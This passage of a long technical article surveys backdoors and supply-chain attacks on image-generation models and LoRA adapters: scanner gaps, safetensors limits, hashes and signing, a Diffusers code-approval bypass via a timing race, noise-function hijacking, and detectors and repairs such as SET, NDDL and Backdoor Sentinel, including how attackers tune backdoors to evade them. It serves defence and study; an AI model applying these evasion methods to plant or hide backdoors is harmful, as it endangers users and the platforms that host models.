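Even so, some malicious code gets through. Heise online's *Hugging Face* reported that researchers found two models with malicious code that Hugging Face had not flagged. Its pickle scanner apparently hadn't recognised one of the files as a pickle. The model that the researchers examined looked like a test of the method rather than a real attack. The fake Privacy Filter was harder for scanners to detect for another reason. Its script downloaded the harmful program later, so the program was never in the repository.

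Civitai documents similar tools for developers. *ModelClamScan* runs ClamAV on a model file, and *ModelHash* computes several hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file. These pages don't establish that every upload has to pass them.

A smaller site, Arc en Ciel, publishes stricter rules. It doesn't normally deliver model files in formats that can contain pickles. It checks that other files have a valid structure, and it offers normal downloads only for files with a clean scan result.

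All these checks look for code or for a badly formed file, and a weight backdoor is neither. A virus scanner compares files with a list of known malicious programs, but no such list could exist for weights, because any number that helps form a backdoor could also appear in a harmless model. It is therefore unsurprising that the platforms failed to flag the PoisonLoRA uploads, and this failure does not indicate that their scanners were bad at finding malware.

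To find a learned backdoor, somebody has to study how the weights behave, which the next section covers.

### What a safe file format prevents

Safetensors is a file format designed to replace pickle. PyTorch describes it as a short header followed by raw data, with no executable code, so loading a safetensors file can't run an attacker's code. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports the results of an outside security audit of the library, which supported its wider use.

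The format also prevents attackers from hiding a program after the weights. According to Düzgün, the safetensors loader rejects any file whose declared contents don't fill it exactly.

But the "safe" in safetensors refers to the security of the computer that loads the file. Hugging Face's *What is safetensors?* explains that a safetensors file holds exactly the same weights as the pickle version, so converting a backdoored model removes any malicious code from the file but leaves the backdoor working as before.

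Safetensors also doesn't protect users from the other files in a repository. The fake Privacy Filter would have been just as dangerous with its weights in safetensors, because users ran a separate script. Models in safetensors can have chat templates too, usually in their own file.

Someone could also hide a program inside the weights. Düzgün mentions *EvilModel*, a 2021 study that wrote malware into the least important digits of a model's numbers. A safetensors loader would presumably accept such a file, since the numbers are valid, but it wouldn't run the program. Other software would have to extract and start it.

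### Hashes, signatures, pinned versions and records

Hashes, signatures, pinned versions and records of origin help users check that a file is the one they meant to get, but they protect against only some kinds of tampering.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. SHA-256, one of those that Civitai computes, gives a number of 256 bits. If $f$ is the original file and $f'$ is the one a user has downloaded, the user checks whether

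$$H(f') = H(f)$$

Changing a single weight changes a model file's SHA-256 hash, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash. Civitai also computes CRC32, an older and much weaker check. It catches accidental damage, but an attacker can easily make an altered file match it.

If an attacker uploads a poisoned adapter, the site will compute $H(f)$ from the poisoned file, and every download will match. The comparison can catch this only if $H(f)$ comes from somewhere the attacker doesn't control, such as the original author's website or a note the user made last year. Each hash also covers only one file. The two adapters in LoRango could both match their hashes, because the backdoor comes from loading them together.

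A signature also identifies who approved the file. The publisher signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Hugging Face lets people sign their changes this way, but states that a signature guarantees only where a file came from, not that it is safe.

Signing helps when an attacker has taken over a publisher's account. The program in the fake Privacy Filter stole browser sessions and saved passwords, which could include a model publisher's login. A thief could use that login to replace the publisher's models, so an attack with malicious code could lead to one with altered weights. The thief couldn't sign the new files as the publisher without the signing key, but may have the key too if it was on the same computer. Signing protects users only if they or their software refuse unsigned files.

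Users can't detect a dishonest publisher by checking a signature, because the person who trains a MasqLoRA adapter can sign it with their own key and the signature will be valid.

Pinning means requesting one exact version of a model instead of the newest one. On Hugging Face, developers do this by including a revision's identifier in the request. Unit 42 recommends pinning as a defence against the reuse of abandoned names. An attacker who recreates the repository would not have the old revision, so the request should fail instead of silently fetching something else. Unit 42 also recommends that sensitive projects check a model and then keep their own copy.

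Pinning would also have helped against the attacker who hid a program in GGUF files and changed the templates later. Users who had pinned the earlier version would still have had the hidden program on disk, but not the template with instructions for them to run it. But if the pinned version already has a backdoor, users will keep it even after the publisher replaces the file with a clean one.

A record of origin describes how someone made a model, including the base model, training data and any merged adapters. This could be the most useful measure for image adapters, because people merge them and upload the results. If an adapter turns out to be poisoned, good records would show which merges contain it. A hash can't do this, because merging produces a new file with a new hash.

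The publisher writes the record, so the record can be false. The fake Privacy Filter had excellent documentation, all of it copied from OpenAI. A signature can show who wrote a record, but checking whether the record is true would often mean repeating the training, which few users could afford.

| What the attacker does | Hash | Signature | Pinned version | Record of origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
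| Publishes their own backdoored model or adapter | No | No, though it links the file to a key | No | Only if it is truthful |
| Alters someone's adapter and passes it off as the original | Yes, if the user has the original's hash | Yes, if the user checks for the author's key | No | Only if the user can check it with the author |
| Alters someone's adapter and offers it as a new version | No, since a new file should have a new hash | No | No | Can point to the original for comparison |
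| Replaces a file that a user has already chosen | Yes, if the user saved the old hash | Yes, unless the attacker has the key | Yes | Only if the user checks it again |
| Publishes a surrogate under their own name | No | No | No | Only if it is truthful |
| Publishes a surrogate under a company's name | No, since the company has released no file | Yes, if the user expects the company's key | No | Yes, if the user checks with the company |

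These measures work best when the attacker has a genuine file to replace or imitate. They do very little when the attacker made the original file, as most attack papers assume. They are especially weak against surrogates, which have no official original. But if a surrogate is presented as a well-known closed generator, the user can check whether the company has released the weights and, if it hasn't, reject the file without any cryptography.

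Knowing a publisher's identity can still help somewhat if the publisher is dishonest. If a publisher has used the same key for years, a discovered backdoor would damage their reputation and lead people to their other files. This won't deter somebody who creates a new account for every upload.

### Flaws in the loading software

A user who has the genuine weights, in a safe format and with the right hash, still needs other software to load them. An attacker who can change that software doesn't need to change the weights.

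Diffusers, Hugging Face's software library for running diffusion models, has about 7 million downloads a month. Some models need extra code, which comes from the same repository as the model. The library is supposed to require the user's approval before running this code. In 2026, Zaban and Shani described several ways around this safeguard, and security databases list them under three entries.

All of them had the same cause. The library checked for extra code while downloading a model, but ran the code at a later stage. If the second stage found code that the first had missed, the library ran it without prompting the user. In one case, the two stages used slightly different rules for what counted as extra code, so a file with a particular name got past the check.

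Another case depended on timing. The library first downloaded a model's settings, checked them, then made a second request for the remaining files. An attacker who changed the repository between the two requests could insert code after the check. Zaban and Shani measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds. If $N$ people a day download a model for the first time, the average number caught by one such change is

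$$\frac{0.3\,N}{86{,}400}$$

since a day has 86,400 seconds. With 10,000 first-time downloads a day, this gives 0.035, so the attacker would need about 29 changes to catch one person. That is too unreliable for attacking a particular victim but might work for someone who owns a popular repository and doesn't mind whom they catch.

A third group of flaws involved code from a second repository or models already on the user's disk. GCVE's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026) records that the check was part of the download step, so anything that skipped the download also skipped the check. Keeping a local copy of a model, which is normally good advice, could therefore leave a user without this protection if the copy contained malicious code.

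Hugging Face fixed the flaws at the end of April 2026, in version 0.38.0 of the library, by moving the check to the point where the code loads. Zaban and Shani advise people to update and pin versions. Pinning should prevent the timing attack, because both requests then refer to the same revision. It wouldn't have stopped the attack that used a file with a special name, because that file could be in the pinned revision from the start.

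An attacker could have exploited any of these flaws without altering the weights, so neither a hash check nor a test of the model's learned behaviour would have detected the attack.

### Changing the random numbers

Malicious code can also control a diffusion model's pictures without changing its weights. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the function that supplies the model's random noise. The attacker must first get code onto the victim's machine, for example through a fake software package. The model file stays bit-for-bit identical to the official one.

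With samplers that add no fresh noise, the finished picture depends only on the weights $\theta$, the starting noise $z_T$ and the encoded prompt $c$:

$$x_0 = f_\theta(z_T, c)$$

The attacker tries different noise until some produces a picture they like for a certain prompt, then makes the noise function return that noise every time. When the victim types the same prompt, the model generates the attacker's picture. For samplers that add noise at every step, the attacker fixes the seed, the number from which the program calculates all its random numbers.

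You et al. compared images using SSIM, a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical images. When the victim used the expected prompt, the score was 1.00 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. This score is unsurprising because the same model with the same prompt and noise should always produce the same image. The attacker is also limited to images that the model could already generate for that prompt.

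When the attacker didn't know the prompt, the attack scored only 0.22 to 0.28 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. You et al. compare this with 0.07 to 0.11 when their defence was active, so the fixed noise clearly had some effect. But in their main experiment, unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.18 without any attack. At the usual setting for how closely the model follows the prompt, the attack scored 0.22, only 0.04 higher, so it gave the attacker little control over the picture. The paper's claim that the attack works "independently of the user's prompt" seems too strong.

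They also report that 98% to 100% of the attack's prohibited images got past Stable Diffusion's safety checker. That result needs some caution because the same table gives cosine distances of 2.2 to 2.6 between the prompts and the images. A cosine distance can't be larger than 2, so at least the label on that measurement is wrong.

The paper calls the attack "inherently undetectable", but this is true only of checks on the weights or on single pictures. A user who typed the same prompt twice would get exactly the same picture, which most people would find odd. Comparing the installed software with a trusted copy could also reveal the replaced function. Hashes, signatures and pinned versions all work for software packages, as long as people apply them to the packages as well as to the model.

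As a defence, You et al. took the starting noise from a hardware device that uses quantum effects to produce unpredictable numbers. The similarity scores fell back to about their normal level. The device stops this attack, but an attacker who can already run code on the machine could instead tamper with the numbers after the device produces them, replace the finished picture, or steal the user's passwords. Keeping the malicious package off the computer would prevent all of these.

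Such access would also solve the main problem with noise triggers like those of BadDiffusion and TooBad. Code like that in *DiffusionHijack* could add the trigger pattern to the noise on the victim's computer, and the backdoored model would then draw the target regardless of the rest of the noise. But the attacker would have to get both a model and a software package onto the same machine, and the package alone would usually let them do worse things.

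## What can defenders detect, given what they can see?

Hashes and signatures can show where a file came from, but finding a backdoor in its weights requires studying how the model behaves. How closely a defender can study the model depends on their access. Someone who downloads it can inspect all of it, an outside auditor may get only logs from the company that runs it, and a customer sees only the images it generates.

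Most of the detectors below judge prompts, and their papers usually report accuracy on equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts. Accuracy alone doesn't separate missed triggers from false alarms, but it does limit them. If $d$ is the share of triggered prompts that a detector catches and $f$ is the share of clean prompts that it wrongly flags, then

$$d - f = 2\times\text{accuracy} - 1$$

At 65% accuracy, the detection rate $d$ is 30 percentage points higher than the false alarm rate $f$. The detector might catch 30% of triggered prompts and flag no clean ones, or catch all triggered prompts and flag 70% of clean ones.

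The papers also report AUROC, the chance that a random triggered prompt gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold above which a prompt counts as suspicious, but in practice a defender has to choose one.

### With the weights: reconstructing the trigger

A defender who has the weights can try to work out the trigger from them, which is called trigger inversion. The methods here look for patterns in the starting noise, such as BadDiffusion's eyeglasses. TERD, a defence from 2024, describes this kind of attack with one formula:

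$$x_t = a_t\,x_0 + b_t\,\varepsilon + c_t\,r$$

This is VillanDiffusion's formula in different notation, where $x_0$ is the target picture and $r$ is the trigger. A backdoored model has to remove $r$ as it denoises, so its noise predictions contain traces of the trigger.

Elijah, the earliest of these defences, uses only the first denoising step. It searches for a pattern $\delta$ that, when added to the starting noise, shifts the model's average prediction by $0.5\,\delta$. Elijah's designers chose the 0.5 by rule of thumb, but it follows from how BadDiffusion works. That attack trains the network to predict $\varepsilon + k_t r$, and the formula for $k_t$ simplifies to

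$$k_t = \frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1+\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

At the noisiest step of Ho and colleagues' schedule, $\alpha_t$ is 0.98 and $\bar\alpha_t$ is almost zero, so $k_t$ is 0.50. When $\bar\alpha_t$ reaches 0.25, $k_t$ has fallen to about 0.43.

PureDiffusion, the method by Truong and Le, uses this factor to search over the first 50 denoising steps. It minimises

$$L(\delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \varepsilon_\theta(x_t(\delta),t) - k_t\,\delta\rVert^2\right]$$

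where $x_t(\delta)$ is the partly denoised image that started from noise containing $\delta$. A second search then refines the pattern. It relies on the fact that a backdoor with a fixed target draws the same picture whatever the rest of the noise looks like. TERD also compares the model's predictions from two different starting noises.

The search returns a pattern even when the model is clean, so the defender must still decide whether that pattern is a trigger. PureDiffusion generates pictures with and without the pattern, and flags the model if those made without it vary at least five times as much as those made with it. It also checks whether the pattern looks unlike ordinary noise, since searching a clean model tends to produce a nearly blank pattern. A backdoor with several targets can evade the first check, and a trigger that resembles noise can evade the second.

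Truong and Le report near-perfect detection accuracy for PureDiffusion. They found that Elijah and TERD worked well on simple triggers such as a white square, but often failed on complex ones or when the attacker had poisoned few training images. However, PureDiffusion did not detect TooBad's faint triggers.

All three methods assume that the trigger is in the noise. There is no $r$ to reconstruct when the trigger is a meaning expressed in the prompt or a second adapter added to the weights.

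### With prompts and internal activations

A defender who runs the model can also watch how it processes each prompt. T2IShield (2024) examines the cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each part of the picture responds to each word. Normally, "dog" and "sofa" have different maps. A trigger word can dominate the prompt and make the other words' maps resemble its own, and T2IShield checks for this similarity.

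T2IShield works well when the trigger is a single character or word. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 99.9% for one version of it against Rickrolling. Against IBA, an attack whose trigger is the grammatical structure of a sentence, the AUROC was 5.5%, far worse than guessing, because the triggered prompts nearly always looked less suspicious than the clean ones. A defender who knew this could reverse the test, but would then miss Rickrolling.

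IBA is designed to leave few traces inside the model. Other attacks are also designed to avoid particular detection signals. SemBD, for example, uses a target that describes several things. A detector that works well against older attacks may therefore do worse once attackers know what it measures.

**Disturbing the attention.** The detector that Li, Li and colleagues propose, SET, changes the attention scores and measures how the model responds. It multiplies the scores by a factor $\lambda$ before the softmax:

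$$R^{\lambda} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\lambda\,\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

A small $\lambda$ spreads attention more evenly over the words, while a large one concentrates it on those with the highest scores. SET tries five factors from 0.2 to 20 and measures how far each moves the layer's output from normal. With only two words, the output changes near $\lambda = 1$ at the rate

$$p_1p_2\,(s_1-s_2)(v_1-v_2)$$

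where $p$ is a word's share of the attention, $s$ its score and $v$ its value. A backdoor that changes either the scores or the values can therefore change the response. SET learns the normal range of responses from 1,000 clean prompts and flags any prompt that falls outside it.

Against IBA, SET had an AUROC of 92.9% but an accuracy of only 64.9%. Its scores separated triggered prompts from clean ones well, but SET has to choose its decision boundary without seeing any triggered prompts, and the boundary ended up in the wrong place. The other detectors in the comparison did worse, with accuracies of 40% to 52%.

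SET is also very sensitive to the number of clean prompts. Its average AUROC was 95.1% with 1,000 prompts, but 44.5% with 1,200 and 61.8% with 800. There is no obvious reason why 200 extra clean prompts should reduce detection so much, and a defender with no triggered examples could not tell that 1,000 was the right number.

**Reading the noise predictions.** An auditor may be able to work without the weights if the company running the model supplies its noise predictions. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, compare each prediction with the next:

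$$D_t = \mathrm{MSE}(\hat\varepsilon_t,\,\hat\varepsilon_{t-1})$$

MSE is the average squared difference. On clean prompts it follows a steady course, while a backdoor makes it jump when it takes effect. The auditor uses 500 clean prompts to find the usual mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ for each step, and flags a prompt if $D_t$ exceeds $\mu_t + k_t\sigma_t$ at any step they check. (This $k_t$ is a tolerance, unrelated to BadDiffusion's.)

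Checking more steps makes a false alarm on a clean prompt more likely. If the values followed a bell curve and the steps were independent, a limit of three standard deviations would flag about 4% of clean prompts over 30 steps and 33% over 300. Backdoor Sentinel therefore varies the limit from 2.5 standard deviations at steps where clean prompts differ most to 6 at steps where they differ least.

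An attacker could train the backdoored model to keep neighbouring predictions close together. When Wang and colleagues tried this, it weakened detection but also spoiled the pictures, with or without the trigger. Detection also became much worse when the clean baseline used a different guidance setting, which controls how closely pictures follow the prompt. The auditor therefore needs a separate baseline for each setting.

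**Predicting the next step.** Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, combine several signals. Their detector, NDDL, needs access to the model's internals. It summarises the attention, the partly denoised image and the predicted noise at each step as a list of $n$ numbers, $r_t$. A small network trained on clean prompts predicts the next list, $\hat r_{t+1}$, and the detector measures the error:

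$$E_t = \frac{1}{n}\lVert r_{t+1}-\hat r_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

NDDL averages the errors over short windows and uses the highest average, so that normal steps do not mask a brief disturbance. Against BadT2I, accuracy was 59% to 64% with any one of the three signals and 99% with all three combined.

The table shows each detector's accuracy in its own paper, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5.

| Attack | SET | Backdoor Sentinel | NDDL |
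|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | 99.3% | 91.2–93.8% | 99.0% |
| Rickrolling | 97.9% | not tested | 98.2% |
| VillanDiffusion | 96.9% | 96.2% | not tested |
| EvilEdit | 65.1% | 74.4% | 98.5% |
| IBA | 64.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Personalisation from a few pictures | not tested | 74.9% | not tested |
| MasqLoRA | not tested | not tested | 98.2% |
| STEBA, a low-cost attack from 2026 | not tested | not tested | 96.8% |

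NDDL appears to be by far the best detector, but the three papers also tested some of the same older detectors and got very different results. One of these older detectors, NaviT2I, hides one word in the prompt at a time and measures how the model's neuron activations change.

| Older detector and attack | Accuracy in the SET paper | In the Backdoor Sentinel paper | In the NDDL paper |
|---|---|---|---|
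| T2IShield on BadT2I | 97.0% | 50.9% | 84.8% |
| T2IShield on EvilEdit | 49.7% | 49.1% | 85.3% |
| NaviT2I on EvilEdit | 61.2% | 63.4% | 94.8% |

On EvilEdit, the first two papers report nearly the same results, but the older detectors did far better in the third, the NDDL paper. That paper used different prompts and a slightly newer model, so its test may have been easier. NDDL's 98.5% on EvilEdit therefore doesn't show that it would beat SET or Backdoor Sentinel under the same conditions.

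A detector with 99% accuracy can still have a false alarm rate of up to 2%, so a service that handles 100,000 clean prompts a day could wrongly flag as many as 2,000 of them.

Accuracy is also lower on some newer models. Backdoor Sentinel averaged 78.5% on SDXL and, after the researchers adapted its signal, 81.1% against BadT2I on Stable Diffusion 3. NDDL stayed above 97% on SDXL but fell to 91.2% against Rickrolling on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 92.3% on PixArt-α, which both use transformers.

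A second adapter causes a problem for all three detectors because they learn what is normal from clean prompts. If the user has loaded both of LoRango's adapters, every prompt activates the backdoor, including the defender's baseline prompts, so the triggered behaviour looks normal. The defender could record the baseline before loading the second adapter, but then a harmless adapter might also look suspicious because it changes the model.

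It is less clear whether these detectors can catch a trigger based on meaning. They might, because they measure the model's response instead of looking for a particular word. The closest evidence is the mixed results on IBA, but IBA's trigger is based on grammar rather than meaning, and these tests did not include SemBD.

NDDL can also identify which words caused an alarm by replacing each word with a filler such as "the" and checking whether the score falls. It found the exact trigger in 98.8% of cases when the trigger was a single token and 89.2% when it was a whole sentence. When the trigger is a meaning rather than specific wording, NDDL might list "cat", "chasing" and "butterfly", which a reviewer could easily take for a mistake.

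### With queries and images only

A customer who sees only finished pictures has much less information. UFID, a detector by Guan and colleagues, makes several altered versions of a prompt, generates a picture from each, and measures how similar the pictures are. Ordinary prompts usually give varied pictures, while a backdoor with a fixed target keeps producing the same one. UFID sets its similarity threshold using a small number of clean prompts. It typically generates four pictures for each prompt it checks, so it takes about four times as much computation as normal use.

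In tests by Li, Li and colleagues, UFID was 99.8% accurate against VillanDiffusion but only 50% to 52% accurate against the other four attacks. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern, with 91.9% for VillanDiffusion and 51% to 67% for the rest. UFID therefore seems to detect one kind of target, a picture that hardly changes. If a backdoor only swaps a dog for a cat or adds a patch in the corner, the rest of the picture can still vary.

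Altering a prompt can also remove part of its meaning, which could switch off a backdoor with a trigger like SemBD's in some of the test pictures. The variety among the pictures would then make the prompt look clean. If the service has loaded a pair of adapters like LoRango's, the prompts used to set UFID's limit would also activate the backdoor.

### Finding what an adapter's page leaves out

Platforms also need to know whether an adapter can draw something that its page doesn't mention. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, built SCOPE to find out from the adapter and a compatible base model alone. It starts from how strongly the adapter's correction $BA$ responds to an encoded prompt $z$:

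$$\lVert BAz\rVert^2 = \sum_j \sigma_j^2\,(v_j^Tz)^2$$

The $v_j$ are the directions the correction responds to, and $\sigma_j$ is the strength of each response. A prompt that lies along the strongest directions is likely to bring out what the adapter learned. SCOPE can measure how closely a prompt lines up with these directions without generating any images, so it can search a very large number of prompts. It then generates images for a short list of prompts, with and without the adapter, and picks a prompt whose images with the adapter are consistent, resemble those from the other prompts on the list, and differ from the base model's.

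The benchmark had 164 adapters for real people, invented people, anime characters and art styles. SCOPE's score was the distance between its pictures and reference pictures of the hidden concept, and a distance of 0.3 or less counted as a match. On a set of Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapters, SCOPE averaged 0.114. The best competing method without hints averaged 0.383, and a method that received example pictures of the hidden concept averaged 0.183.

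SCOPE performed worse when a meaningless trigger hid the concept. The average distance for real and invented people rose from 0.129 to 0.252, which still counts as a match. For invented people on SDXL, however, the average was 0.358.

A creator who knows how SCOPE works can train an adapter to spread its correction over many directions. Qiu and colleagues tested 29 such adapters. Of these, 25 could still draw their concept, and SCOPE missed one of the 25, which is compatible with a true miss rate of anywhere from about 0.1% to 20%. The adapters also had readable triggers, but a creator with something to hide would probably use a meaningless trigger as well as spreading the correction.

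SCOPE is less suited to detecting backdoors because it looks for the one concept that dominates an adapter, which in a backdoored adapter is probably the advertised one. It could correctly find a MasqLoRA adapter's advertised style and miss what the trigger does. Qiu and colleagues themselves warn that finding no undisclosed concept is not evidence that an adapter is harmless.

More direct evidence on telling poisoned adapters from clean ones exists, but it comes from language models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* added short test phrases to the inputs of 34 adapters and looked for phrases that changed the answers. The test separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly when some phrases shared tokens with the trigger. When none did, it caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters and flagged no clean ones.

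The same paper also measured how much the size of the correction varies from layer to layer, which doesn't require running the model. This method worked perfectly on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but its AUROC was only 65% on one with 7 billion. The detection threshold also depended on the adapter's rank. A threshold set for rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A platform could read the rank from the adapter's settings and adjust the threshold, but it would need reference adapters for each base model.

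### Screening a whole platform

Suppose a site hosts 100,000 adapters, of which 10 have a backdoor. Its scanner catches 95% of backdoored adapters and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. The expected numbers are

$$10\times0.95 = 9.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 99{,}990\times0.01 \approx 1{,}000$$

The scanner raises about 1,000 false alarms and 9 or 10 true ones, so more than 99% of the adapters it flags are clean. If each manual check takes ten minutes, reviewing them all will take about 168 hours. Automatically removing every flagged file would punish about 1,000 innocent creators.

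For half of the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,500. Showing that a scanner is this good would require testing it on more than 30,000 clean adapters without a false alarm. The language-model study had 34 adapters. Even if all of them had been clean, finding no false alarms would not rule out a false alarm rate of 8%.

A second scanner could recheck the flagged adapters. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first scanner's, about 10 harmless adapters and 9 backdoored ones would still be flagged. In practice the errors would probably overlap, because an unusual but harmless adapter could trigger both scanners.

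Even a perfect scanner that checks one file at a time would miss a pair like LoRango's, because the backdoor does not exist until both files are loaded. Testing every pair is impractical because the site's 100,000 adapters make about 5 billion pairs, which would take one GPU nearly 1,600 years at ten seconds each. A pair scanner with a 1% false alarm rate would also flag about 50 million harmless pairs.

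A site with an online generator could instead test only the adapter combinations that people load, using LoRango's four-picture comparison on each one. But harmless adapters also interact, so the site would first have to measure how much interaction is normal.

### Removing a backdoor

When a defender finds a backdoor in a complete model, the simplest response is to stop using the model. A company that has trained the model further on its own data may want to repair it instead. Wang and colleagues offer a repair method that starts from one flagged prompt, and the defender doesn't need to know which part of the prompt is the trigger.

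A language model writes 100 longer versions of the prompt, keeping the original wording. A clean reference model and the backdoored model then each generate images from these prompts. The repair retrains the backdoored model at the denoising steps where the backdoor takes effect, so that it denoises the clean images correctly even when the prompt contains the trigger. It also pushes apart the model's predictions for the clean and backdoored images. The repair takes about three minutes on one data-centre GPU.

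The researchers compared it with UCE and REFACT, two concept-editing methods that require the defender to know the trigger. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR), then the FID on ordinary prompts.

| Attack | Before repair | Backdoor Sentinel | UCE | REFACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one token | 100%, 39.3 | 0%, 43.5 | 0.8%, 128.5 | 0.5%, 39.4 |
| BadT2I, sentence | 100%, 41.2 | 0%, 46.6 | 0.1%, 46.7 | 74.5%, 41.2 |
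| EvilEdit | 46.8%, 36.3 | 4%, 44.4 | 0.6%, 112.4 | 37.3%, 36.8 |
| Personalisation | 92.9%, 54.8 | 2%, 35.1 | 91.4%, 73.3 | 81.7%, 54.8 |

Backdoor Sentinel was the only defense that cut the attack success rate (ASR) to 4% or less in all four cases. Its average FID hardly changed, from 42.9 to 42.4, but only because a large improvement in one case offset the other three, where ordinary pictures got worse by 4 to 8 points. The improvement probably occurred because that attack had already damaged the model and training on the reference model's pictures undid some of the harm.

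Repairing a backdoored model can badly degrade its images. UCE nearly eliminated the EvilEdit backdoor but tripled the FID. EvilEdit had made "beautiful dog" mean a zebra, and UCE then left the phrase with no meaning, so it didn't produce a dog either. REFACT preserved ordinary images almost perfectly but removed only the single-token backdoor. Pruning also greatly reduced image quality in the SemBD tests.

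Backdoor Sentinel can repair a model only after a detector has caught at least one triggered prompt, which is least likely for the best-hidden backdoors. The repair also needs a reference model that generates the correct image for that prompt. The reference can be a different kind of model (Stable Diffusion 1.4 was the reference for SDXL), but it may be hard to find if the backdoored model can generate images that no other model can.

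A backdoor in a separate adapter is much easier to remove than one in the base model's weights, because the user can unload the file and get the base model back unchanged. Unloading either of LoRango's two adapters is enough. If someone has merged the adapter into the base model's weights, the user has to subtract it or download a clean copy of the base model.
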